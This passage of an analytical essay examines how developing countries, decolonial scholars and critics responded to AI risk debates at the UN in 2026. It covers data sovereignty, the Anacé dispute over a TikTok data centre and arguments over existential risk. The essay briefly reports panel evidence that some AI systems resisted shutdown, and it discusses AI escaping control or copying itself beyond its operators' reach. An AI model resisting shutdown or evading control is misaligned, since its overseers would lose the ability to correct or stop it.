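The Scientific Panel's preliminary report raised many issues for delegates in Geneva to take up. Guterres summarised it as three warnings. The first was about speed, because AI systems are writing code, acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight. The second was about power, because a handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing capacity, data and talent. The third was about truth, because AI-generated lies can now persuade people as effectively as facts.

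The G77 welcomed the report but focused mainly on its warning about power. It said the Panel had confirmed "through scientific evidence" many concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process. The group listed the concentration of computing, data and expertise, unequal access to AI, and the danger that, without more investment, AI would reinforce inequality. The group did not mention systems that act with less oversight, or the Panel's evidence that some had resisted attempts to shut them down.

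That omission is weak evidence of what the members think, because 134 countries had to agree on their reaction to a new report, and the quickest way was to endorse findings that matched what they had been saying since January. The group also described human oversight and "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI as essential. A ministry with no specialist staff cannot test a model, even if it has signed up to such principles, and the group insisted that countries needed concrete support to put them into practice.

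The Panel's reception was warmer than the earlier quarrel over its links to governments might have suggested. In July the G77 praised it as "independent, multidisciplinary and evidence-based". In April the group had complained that the programme left too little time to question the experts, which suggests that its members expected to use the science.

In May the group had made a statement more directly relevant to catastrophic risk: "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." In European law, "systemic risk" includes serious dangers from the most capable AI models, so people who worry about loss of control would welcome the sentence. But the group then called for safeguards against discrimination, bias, exclusion and "other potential harms". It may have meant only social harms, or it may have chosen a term broad enough to cover catastrophic risks too. Either way,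 developing countries had jointly rejected the idea that companies' own promises are enough.

The South Centre asked that developing countries take part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks", which suggests it sees safety testing as worth taking part in. This is one of the few requests in these joint positions that an institute that tests frontier AI models could act on directly, for instance by inviting testers from Nairobi or Jakarta.

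### The Security Council on 23 September

The Security Council heard a much more alarming account of AI in the same week as the leaders' speeches. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole". Yoshua Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" and described a threat that no member could contain alone.

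Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, responded that developing countries must be more than "mere users" of technology that others design. She said they should not simply receive standards they had no adequate part in creating, and that technological change should not reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Her national speech repeated an argument from the G77's joint position in May with almost the same wording, "mere users" instead of "mere consumers".

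Wagner did not dispute the danger in her reported remarks. Congo supplies much of the world's cobalt and has one of the most brutal colonial histories in Africa, so she could easily have answered the executives by talking about minerals or empire. Instead she asked for a larger part in writing the standards, which makes most sense if the standards are going to matter. One minister's remarks don't show how other developing countries reacted. Dunya News adds only that leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America voiced growing concern about AI that week, after several safety breaches and researchers' warnings of severe risks.

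Donald Trump was the leader who dismissed the danger, calling concern about AI risks a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On that evidence, the sharpest disagreement at the UN over whether to take catastrophic risk seriously was not between North and South. OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded part of the developing countries' case when he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions. He wanted governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions.

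Governments may disagree more about which forum should act than about the danger itself. The Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can veto any of its resolutions. In May, the G77 had warned that an approach which excludes most of the world's population would be "neither sustainable nor acceptable". If the Council alone wrote a rule on loss of control, it would invite that objection, even from governments that wanted the rule. In the general debate, Guterres proposed common safeguards and a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and a role for every country. That framework would give developing countries the voice they ask for, but it would still depend on the consent of the United States and China, which could do most to enforce it.

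## Do governments mean what the scholars meant?

Governments at the UN mostly avoid the word "colonial", but they increasingly claim sovereignty over data, in language similar to that of scholars and Indigenous movements. Ministers usually claim this control for the state, while the Indigenous researchers who developed the idea of data sovereignty claimed it for particular peoples, who can assert it against a state.

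### Sovereignty for whom?

In *Data sovereignty, of whom?*, Kovacs and Ranganathan (2019) examine how India's government was using the idea of data sovereignty. They accept Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism and understand why sovereignty appeals to a formerly colonised country. But they warn against assuming that any claim to sovereignty will liberate people, because colonial powers also used it to defend their rule. Kovacs and Ranganathan ask who is making the claim and who gains from it.

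India's draft e-commerce policy of 2019 shows why the scholars were worried. It first accepts that data about an Indian belongs to that person. It then argues that even anonymised data never fully separates from the people it describes, and so resembles a commons. Finally, it calls the country's data a national asset that the government "holds in trust" and can grant others rights to use, as it does with a mine or radio spectrum. This reasoning turns each person from the owner of their data into one of more than a billion beneficiaries, and lets officials decide which firms may use it.

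The draft named Māori and First Nations data organisations as examples of people reclaiming control. Kovacs and Ranganathan reject the comparison because Indigenous data sovereignty starts from an understanding of who belongs to the community, and the draft never defined a community. They add that Indian commons have often excluded people, for instance when villages kept lower castes from using shared wells.

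Joshi's *Interrogating India's quest for data sovereignty* says the same draft argued for treating data like other resources over which a country has a sovereign right. The South Centre's 2026 proposal to call training data a sovereign resource therefore resembles a national policy that critics of data colonialism attacked seven years earlier.

Governments, as well as foreign companies, can harm people through the data they hold. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, uses fingerprints to check who may collect subsidised food. Kovacs and Ranganathan cite reports that people lost their rations when fingerprint checks failed, and that some starved as a result, although the law did not allow officials to refuse benefits for that reason. Some HIV patients reportedly dropped out of treatment after their patient cards were linked to Aadhaar. Keeping the records on Indian servers would not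 have helped any of these people.

Keeping data in India could also make surveillance easier. Mukesh Ambani's company Reliance Jio, which supported the idea, said Indian law enforcement should have full access to users' data, including decryption keys. Kovacs and Ranganathan concluded that such policies mostly moved power to domestic elites. In a shorter article, *The seduction of data sovereignty in India*, Ranganathan called the government's approach "a lost chance to meaningfully grapple with data colonisation".

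Later legislation partly confirmed their warning. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 dropped the earlier plan to require local storage of all personal data, and generally lets companies send data abroad unless the government restricts the destination. But it lets the government exempt its own agencies from the Act on grounds that include the sovereignty of India. The government thus gave up much of its claim against foreign companies while keeping wide powers over its citizens' data.

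Still, communities often need a state to act for them. A village cannot fine Google or force a cloud provider to open its records. Kovacs and Ranganathan themselves saw promise in a 2018 proposal by an Indian expert committee to allow class actions when misuse of data harms a whole community. Such a law would give people rights they could enforce, whereas the e-commerce draft used the same idea of "community data" to justify government control.

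### The Anacé and the TikTok data centre

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has made one of the clearest statements of the critique by a head of state. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said that a few conglomerates appropriate the data of citizens, companies and governments without a fair return. He said that when a few control algorithms and infrastructure, "it is not innovation but domination" (Lokmat Times' *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit*). His officials told the same summit that digital sovereignty should guide Brazil's use of AI (India Abroad's *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty*, 2026).

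A month earlier, builders had started work on a data centre for TikTok at Pecém, a port and industrial zone in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The Anacé, an Indigenous people, have long claimed the land. They had complained to federal authorities in August 2025 that nobody had consulted them, according to Rest of World's *Brazil* (2025). Brazil has ratified the ILO's Convention 169, which gives Indigenous peoples a right to consultation on measures that may affect them directly.

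In December the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, FUNAI, asked Ceará's environmental regulator to suspend the building licence. Folha de São Paulo's *Brazil* (2025) reported that the regulator had accepted a simplified environmental report on the grounds that it had no specific category for data-processing complexes. The companies said they had complied strictly with environmental law. The National Human Rights Council visited Anacé communities the following July to investigate possible rights violations, according to Brasil de Fato's *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais* (2026).

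Federal prosecutors and public defenders went to court in September 2026 to prevent the TikTok data centre from operating until the Anacé have been consulted and the developer has produced a full environmental impact study (Monteiro, 2026, *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*). They also want monitoring of the centre's effects on water, electricity, noise and other nearby communities. Four civil-society groups went further and demanded an immediate halt to construction (Fischer, 2026, *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok*).

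The developer, Omnia, does not expect the lawsuit to delay it. By mid-September it had finished the structure of the first building and still planned to open the centre in July 2027, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026). The prosecutors are asking for a consultation before the centre opens, but by then the Anacé may have little left to decide about the use of the land.

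Some public bodies helped the TikTok data centre and others opposed it, so Lula's government did not simply override the Anacé. Ceará's state government authorised the project, a federal agency objected, and the prosecutors who sued are independent of the president. But BNamericas reported in *Brazil grants connection priority to TikTok data center in Ceará* (2026) that the project also received priority for connection to the electricity grid. Brazil claims sovereignty at the UN on behalf of all these bodies and the Anacé.

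### Investment or less extraction?

The dispute over the Ceará data centre is closer to older arguments about extractivism than to complaints about taking Brazilians' data, because the project uses local land and electricity to serve customers elsewhere. TikTok says the centre's services are "intended exclusively for external markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* page. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, has contracted all of the initial 200 megawatts of capacity.

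Critics also worry about water, since the region is prone to drought. Omnia estimates that its closed-loop cooling system will need less than 30 cubic metres a day, roughly what 200 people use at home. If that is right, electricity is the greater burden. Drawing 200 megawatts continuously would use about as much electricity as several hundred thousand Brazilian homes.

The appeal to a government is also clear, since the developers plan to invest about 200 billion reais by 2035. At the summit where he spoke of domination, Lula also met Google's chief executive and presented Brazil's plan to attract data-centre investment, according to Telangana Today's *Lula hails India AI summit, says digital world returns to homeland*. Two months later, his communications minister predicted that Brazil would become a major hub for processing and storing AI data (IntelliNews' *Brazil bets on AI data hub ambitions*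 (2026)).

Lula had promoted "sustainable data centers" in an earlier speech to the General Assembly but did not mention that his government's proposal relied on tax breaks. Experts cited in Tech Policy Press's *At UNGA, Lula Defends Democracy and Brazil's Efforts to Regulate Tech* objected that Brazil was giving up tax revenue and natural resources without ensuring that it would advance in return.

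These positions can be consistent. If the problem is that a few companies control the infrastructure, a country may reasonably want infrastructure of its own. In August 2026 Lula announced a supercomputer, a "Brazilian Cloud" and chips based on open designs, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026). Those projects could reduce the dependence Kwet describes. A data centre whose entire initial capacity goes to one foreign client does much less to reduce it, though it also counts as investment in AI.

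A public cloud could still extract data from Brazilians, so it would not satisfy Couldry and Mejias. Governments mostly ask for computing power, finance and training. Their agenda overlaps with that of the civil-society coalitions, which want public computing as well as corporate liability. But the G77's requests for money and technology include no obvious equivalent to the Anacé's demand to be consulted before anyone builds on land they claim.

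Even training, which appears to be the safest of those requests, can deepen dependence. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 specialists in AI ethics, including a Latin American employee of a large technology company whom they call Jules. Jules described "AI skilling" as a way to enter markets in the Global South, because it teaches people to use the company's chatbot and creates "a long-term relationship with a future customer". Jules also said that a few million dollars from the company can attract much larger sums from the World Bank or the US government.

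That is one person's account of one company, but it shows why the content of training matters. A government can meet its training target by teaching officials to write prompts for a particular chatbot or to audit any chatbot, but only the auditing course would help a regulator challenge the supplier.

### China's two positions

ByteDance, the customer in Ceará, is Chinese. Couldry and Mejias's critique and the civil-society coalitions' statement both cover Chinese companies, but the G77's complaint about companies "mainly from the North" does not clearly cover ByteDance.

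A researcher at a South African government research organisation, whom Radiya-Dixit and Christin call Palesa, said that China supplies internet cables in Africa and can therefore shape the discussion about them. China and South Africa both call themselves part of the Global South, she said, but "their Global South and our Global South is not the same". In her view, the EU, the United States and China are all pushing South Africa around.

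Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite a 2020 chapter by Arun that sorts such cases better than a North-South division does. A Northern company may export a harmful product, as Facebook did in Myanmar. A Southern elite may exploit its own population, and Arun's example of this is Aadhaar. One Southern country may exploit another, as when China exports surveillance technology. Scholars can condemn all three, but developing countries issuing a joint statement are most likely to condemn only the first, because the governments responsible for the others help write it.

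A small country may sensibly accept China's help in negotiations and keep its complaints about Chinese suppliers for private talks. But it is then using the critique selectively, so readers cannot take the joint statement as a full account of which companies worry its delegates.

### Who speaks for the Global South?

The people Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed had doubts about the term "Global South". Aida, an Ethiopian researcher, said that nobody in the Global South would naturally come to it and that grouping all these countries together was "a very Western thing". Carmo, a Black Brazilian, said that the term sometimes represents white elites in São Paulo or Cape Town. He thought lower-caste Indians were often closer in experience to Black Brazilians than those elites were.

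Png objected that the term hides differences between countries. From their interviews, the researchers identified several other problems with it. The term suggests that the countries it covers are backward in AI and its regulation, implies that people there do not understand technology, and casts them as a market for products made elsewhere. Diego, a Black Brazilian, recalled that when facial recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, the media blamed Brazilian police for using it badly. He thought this hid the problems with the technology and with any police force's use of it.

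Yet 18 of the 20 specialists had used "Global South" in their own published material, and only two of them did so in an openly critical way. Several said that journals and funders encouraged the term. Gabriela, a Latin American researcher, compared the situation to web addresses, where ".com" passes for neutral but everyone else needs a country code. US researchers don't have to specify that their results are American, while she has to present a study of her own country as informing work on the Global South.

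These interviews are good evidence of pressure inside an international research community, but not of what the public thinks. The researchers contacted 60 people and interviewed only English speakers, 15 of whom had doctorates and six of whom worked at US institutions. Only one interviewee worked in government. Diplomats may like the term more, because it helps them negotiate together.

The digital anthropologist Payal Arora, of Utrecht University, challenges the critics more directly. In *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), she argues that Western commentators have become so gloomy about technology that they overlook how hopeful many young people elsewhere are. A phone may give a young woman privacy, income or entertainment that her family and local employers do not. Arora thinks such users are aware of the risks but have fewer alternatives, and that scholars who portray them mainly as victims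 ignore the choices they make.

Large surveys by the polling company Ipsos, the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, and the Pew Research Center give her partial support.

| Survey | Sample | Relevant results |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2024 | 23,685 adults in 32 countries | 83% in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States |
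| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | 57% in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies |
| Pew, 2025 | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% more excited; 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half in the United States |

The first two surveys ran online, so they missed people without internet access. Ipsos warns that its samples in many poorer countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. This could matter a lot, because many Kenyans told Pew they had heard little or nothing about AI, and they may have little in common with an enthusiastic internet user in Nairobi.

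Even perfect samples would not settle the argument about colonialism, because none of these results shows whether respondents thought the terms of exchange were fair. A person can welcome a chatbot and still object to how its maker treats data labellers. Couldry and Mejias could answer that colonial systems have always offered conveniences that make them look natural. But if they treat every satisfied user as deceived, no user's opinion could count against their theory. The surveys do suggest that, at least among people online, governments asking for more access to AI are closer to public opinion than campaigners who call for boycotts.

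### Is decolonisation a metaphor?

In *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), the education scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and life. They object to using the word for a better curriculum or a fairer institution, because this can let people feel that they have dealt with colonialism without giving anything back. They call such evasions "settler moves to innocence". According to Radiya-Dixit and Christin, they also criticise phrases like "the South within the Global North" for blurring the differences between Indigenous peoples, descendants of enslaved people and immigrants from colonised countries.

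Much of decolonial AI would fail this test. A model card or a citizens' jury may improve an AI system, but neither returns land. Couldry and Mejias insist that data colonialism is literal, but their proposal would fail too, because their remedy concerns control over data, not land. The Anacé's case meets the test because they claim the land under the data centre. Brazil is itself a settler society, so its government cannot present the conflict solely as one between a colonised nation and foreign companies.

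The test is less useful for countries such as Ghana and India, which regained their territory at independence, because coloniality can outlast such a transfer. If "colonial" could refer only to land, their governments could not use it to describe dependence that has colonial origins. A better rule would be to reserve "decolonisation" for cases where somebody gives up land or power, and not to use it for improvements such as a fairer dataset.

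Coalitions have a reason to resist such precision, since a term that described every member accurately would be too long to use in negotiations. Radiya-Dixit and Christin draw on the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak's idea of strategic essentialism, in which members of a group temporarily emphasise what they share to win rights, while knowing how much they differ. Ghana alone has little bargaining power over a cloud company, but 134 countries together can at least influence a UN text.

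Radiya-Dixit and Christin accept this use of "Global South" as a temporary tactic but recommend naming particular countries and communities wherever possible. National delegations could easily do that in their own speeches, but it would be much harder in a joint statement, because a G77 text naming the Anacé would need Brazil's consent.

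## Do decolonial scholars reject catastrophic risk?

Few of the decolonial scholars who discuss catastrophic risk deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. More often they object to who defines the danger, who profits from the warnings, or how much attention the danger gets compared with harms that are already happening. One article may make several of these objections, so readers can easily mistake its author for a sceptic. The difference matters to governments because only the claim that the danger is not real would justify ignoring it.

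### What the founding texts say

*Decolonial AI* comes closest to accepting the risk agenda. When Mohamed and colleagues object that early guidelines overlooked the people whom risks to peace and security would hit first, they assume the risks are real. They also present decolonial theory as a way to use the history of colonial power to anticipate the harm a new technology may do. That approach makes it hard to dismiss a danger merely because it lies in the future. In that discussion, however, they do not say how likely a catastrophe is or how much effort should go into preventing it.

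Mejias and Couldry's position is harder to determine. In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry (2024) write that Sam Altman of OpenAI considers the chance to solve humanity's problems "worth the risk of destroying the world as we know it". They then restate his gamble as the possibility that AI "ends up massively disrupting social values and institutions". People can survive such disruption, but those who warn about loss of control mean that people might not survive at all. Mejias and Couldry neither accept nor dispute that possibility in this passage.

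When Mejias and Couldry apply the word "extermination" to technology companies, they mean the slow destruction of livelihoods and ways of life. They compare this to the way cheap British textiles ruined Indian spinners and weavers. In Alves and Morato's *Interview with Nick Couldry*, Couldry warns of "the corporatization of the mind". They are therefore worried about a social catastrophe that companies cause by doing what they intend to do, which is a different event from a loss of control of AI and has different causes.

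Quijano's essay on coloniality is about the aftermath of European conquest and does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI. Someone could accept everything he wrote and believe either that an AI system will obey its operators or that it won't, because that is an engineering question.

### Critics who doubt the danger itself

The fullest case against extinction by AI comes from outside decolonial scholarship. In 2023 three academics in Montreal and a vice president of Google called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*). They reason from how species have died out. One species can destroy another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. AI could do without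 people only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

Even Richards and colleagues concede that such an extinction is "not an impossibility", and they would let some research on it continue. They object to making its prevention a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this reasoning the checkpoints argument and find it much stronger before anyone builds a superintelligence than afterwards. Until then, people can still choose not to build one. Once it exists, a system that greatly exceeded people at planning and persuasion might earn money on financial markets or manipulate people into helping it, so its dependence on them would protect them less than it seems.

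Not everyone has equal access to these checkpoints, though. Executives and officials in the United States and China can decide whether to train a more powerful model, but a minister in Accra cannot. If safety depends on people intervening in time, the case for giving other countries a say is stronger. Richards and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from combining their argument with Png's concern about who sets the agenda.

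Scepticism also exists in the Global South. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which by his account predict that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He tests each step in their reasoning, from explosive growth in machine intelligence to a superintelligence with lethal aims. El Louadi works at the University of Tunis, but his argument is about technology, and its merit doesn't depend on where he works. It also concerns forecasts of near-certain doom, so a reader could accept it and still think that a much smaller chance of disaster deserved precautions.

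### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models and later founded the research institute DAIR. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have offered the best-known account of where the fear of extinction by AI comes from. They group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements hope to improve human beings through technology, spread intelligence through space, or do as much good as possible for a very long future.

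DAIR presents Gebru and Torres's paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to why the industry wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do. Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL movements to early twentieth-century eugenics and its ranking of people by intelligence. As Silva and Oduro summarise the argument, followers of these movements believe AGI promises a paradise and threatens an apocalypse, because a technology powerful enough to create the first could also cause the second. Believers take the threat as a reason to build AGI before somebody less careful does.

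This account helps to explain how a company can warn that its product might kill everyone and still keep making it, but it does not show that the warning is false. Correlation coefficients are still useful even though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped to found modern statistics, were leading eugenicists. The history of an idea can explain why funders noticed one danger and neglected others, but whether the danger is real depends on how AI systems behave.

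Gebru and Torres also make a safety argument unrelated to eugenics. According to Jaiswal (2025), they hold in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that nobody can design a system to be safe if its applications are "undefined". Engineers can test a bridge because they know roughly what will cross it, but nobody can list all the conditions in which a general-purpose system has to work, so nobody can test it against them. Gebru and Torres would rather see researchers build systems for defined tasks. Many people who fear loss of control would welcome that, so the two groups disagree less about whether companies should be racing to build AGI than their quarrel suggests.

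The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Gebru had left Google. Several of the paper's co-authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said the letter's priorities and narrative benefited the institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

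Reuters reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk started his own AI company a few months later, so a pause for the leading laboratories could have suited him. But a pause would also have cost those laboratories money, and an industry that only wanted publicity would have had little need to ask for one. The US government, which wants American companies to stay ahead, has since opposed a pause. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development.

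Some writers in this debate work for organizations with an interest in it. Uuk, who co-wrote the philosophers' analysis of arguments against existential risk, works for the institute that published the letter, and one of the writers who called the risk an illusion works for Google. Readers have good reason to check such affiliations, but they still have to assess the arguments.

### Harm that is existential for one population

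Aditya Singh, then a doctoral student in Edinburgh, and Daniel Vale, then one in Leiden, took a different approach in a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, argue that AI may already be causing existential harm, and that people in the North fail to see it because they define the term to suit themselves. Their argument has five steps:

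1. Whether a hazard is existential depends on how vulnerable and exposed people are, as well as on the hazard itself.
2. Colonial history has left many Southern populations more vulnerable and exposed than Northern ones.
3. AI development led by the North already causes these populations military, economic and environmental harm.
4. They therefore face risks now, or will soon, of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that writers on superintelligence predict.
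5. These risks deserve greater concern than superintelligence does.

The first step is sound, and disaster researchers would recognise it. An earthquake that damages a few buildings in Tokyo can kill tens of thousands of people in Port-au-Prince. The second step is plausible as a generalisation, although it covers countries as different as Singapore and Haiti.

Singh and Vale's evidence for the third step is uneven. Their military cases include American and Israeli strikes in the Middle East and Africa, and a UN report on Libya that described weapons with a "fire, forget and find" capability pursuing retreating forces. Some of the civilian deaths they cite occurred in 2012 or earlier, when people piloted the drones remotely and AI played little part. The Libyan case does involve autonomy, but it fits poorly with their account of Northern states testing weapons on Southern populations, because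 forces allied with the government in Tripoli used a Turkish drone.

The economic case concerns call centres. Singh and Vale quote an industry estimate that companies used chatbots less than 10 percent of the time before the pandemic and might use them 35 percent of the time by the end of 2021. In a country such as the Philippines, where call centres employ many people, this shift could leave families without an income and with little public support. The environmental case concerns mining, electronic waste and weak regulation. Both concerns are serious, but it is hard to say how much of the mining or waste is due to AI rather than to phones, cars and televisions.

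The fourth step goes well beyond this evidence. Deaths, unemployment and pollution can be terrible without threatening a population's existence, and Singh and Vale do not identify a people whom AI is likely to destroy. But a mine for AI hardware could poison the only river a small Amazonian people depends on. If that people then ceased to exist as a community, "existential" would accurately describe the harm.

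But that would still be a different claim from the one safety researchers make. "AI could destroy this people" and "AI could destroy humanity" may both be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Human extinction would also kill everyone in the Global South, so someone who cared only about people there would have reason to prevent it. Redefining existential risk to include the poisoned river adds a danger, but it does not make an engineered pandemic less lethal or an AI system that doesn't follow instructions easier to control.

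The two dangers also call for different remedies. A stronger mining law and a right to be consulted might save the river, but neither would prevent an AI system from copying itself to servers its operators do not control. Anyone who uses one word for both dangers should say which they mean before asking a government to spend money.

Singh and Vale have a better argument, which they take from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition they are criticising. Besides extinction, Bostrom counts as existential what he calls "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale suggest that this description should also fit a future in which humanity escapes a hostile superintelligence but, in doing so, causes ecological collapse and widespread misery in vulnerable populations. They could be right, provided the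 misery was irremediable. Poverty alone does not meet that condition, because many countries have become much less poor, but the condition would be met if whoever controlled the most capable AI could make today's hierarchy permanent. In that case the outcome that decolonial scholars fear would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition.

They are less persuasive when they criticise Bostrom's values. They say he regards extinction as a loss because it would prevent humanity from colonising other planets, which they see as a form of capital accumulation. Even if a reader agrees and has no interest in settling Mars, the deaths of eight billion people would still be the worst event in history.

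Local harm could also become global. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems may "magnify, complicate, or exacerbate other existential risks". Suppose that automated propaganda destroyed trust between two nuclear-armed neighbours, or left people unwilling to believe health officials during a pandemic. The first harm would be local and political, but it could make a nuclear war more likely or the pandemic deadlier. The paper calls itself only a first step and does not estimate how likely such chains of events are. Even so, it shows how present harms could lead to catastrophe, which Singh and Vale's new definition does not do.

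### Whose world ends?

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury had already asked in 2020 who is included when people speak of the end of "the world". The political theorist Joe Davidson discusses their work in *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024), mainly in connection with climate change. He reports their view that apocalyptic warnings involve a false universalism. Such warnings often express the fears of prosperous people in the Global North and sideline the contributions of environmentalists in the Global South.

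Many peoples have already lived through the end of a world. Within a few decades of Columbus's arrival, for example, disease, forced labour and violence had killed most of the Taíno of the Caribbean. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay from the climate justice movement, says that the author's family and colleagues grew up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds".

Scholars can reasonably cite this history to object when someone describes catastrophe as a new idea or a purely future one, but it gives them little reason to doubt that catastrophe can happen. If anything, the Taíno experience suggests that people should worry when a more powerful newcomer does not share their interests. We can't infer an AI system's goals from the comparison, but scholars of conquest have less reason than most people to assume that things will turn out well.

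The charge of false universalism is strongest for disasters that fall short of extinction. An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of the population where hospitals have few beds and vaccines arrive late, as they did in much of Africa during Covid-19. If a plan to protect "humanity" stockpiles vaccines only in rich countries, it covers only some people, which is a reason to improve the plan. Extinction, by contrast, would kill everyone, no matter who first thought of the risk.

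Davidson calls apocalyptic language dangerous but does not want to abandon it. He borrows from just war theory, which judges a war by its cause and conduct as well as its consequences. He considers visions of the end "from below" defensible because they can clarify an oppressed group's situation and open political possibilities, but not those "from above", by people who already hold power. An AI executive's warning would presumably count as a vision from above. That might be a reason to distrust the executive's proposals, but Davidson's test concerns the politics of a warning, not its accuracy, and powerful people are sometimes right about a danger, particularly one they are creating.

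In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) address a milder version of this criticism to the UN. They argue that what counts as the "worst case" for AI depends partly on a culture's idea of intelligence. They describe what they consider a more realistic worst case, in which rich countries and companies write the rules and everyone else becomes a "legislative periphery". They don't think existential risks should be dismissed altogether, but they question, from a Southern point of view, whether those risks should come first.

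That is a dispute about priorities. Culture may well affect how people rank the loss of a language against a small chance of a very large disaster, but it does not affect how large that chance is.

### Does the fear of catastrophe crowd out present harm?

The distraction argument appears in almost all of this literature. Singh and Vale end by writing that far-off apocalypses "distract from the real military, economic and environmental hazards experienced by the South". In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, human rights advocates likewise say that "AI safety" currently diverts attention from AI's unequal effects. Unlike most objections to the risk agenda, this one is a causal claim that researchers can test.

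According to Swoboda and colleagues, the argument holds only if talk of existential risk has certain effects and those effects draw attention away from present harm. The effects are more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who want to regulate themselves, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for technology that does not yet exist.

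They doubt nearly every part of this. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about regulation, but by playing down risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

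Swoboda and colleagues show that the argument's supporters have assumed a good deal, but their analysis also has gaps. Its political examples are mostly American, and none concerns what developing countries were unable to discuss. They accept that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk but consider this normal for an international meeting, much as climate summits give priority to global warming over habitat loss. A delegate from a country with little say in the summit's agenda might reply that this choice of priority was what they objected to. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing racist material from a dataset may do a lot to reduce bias without helping to prevent loss of control.

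The best experimental evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in style.

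Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average change among those who had read about existential risk. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least that large, after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Probability by chance |
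|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
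| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The alarming headlines made people more worried about existential harm without reliably making them less worried about immediate harm. In the first experiment, participants became more worried about both. In the third, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

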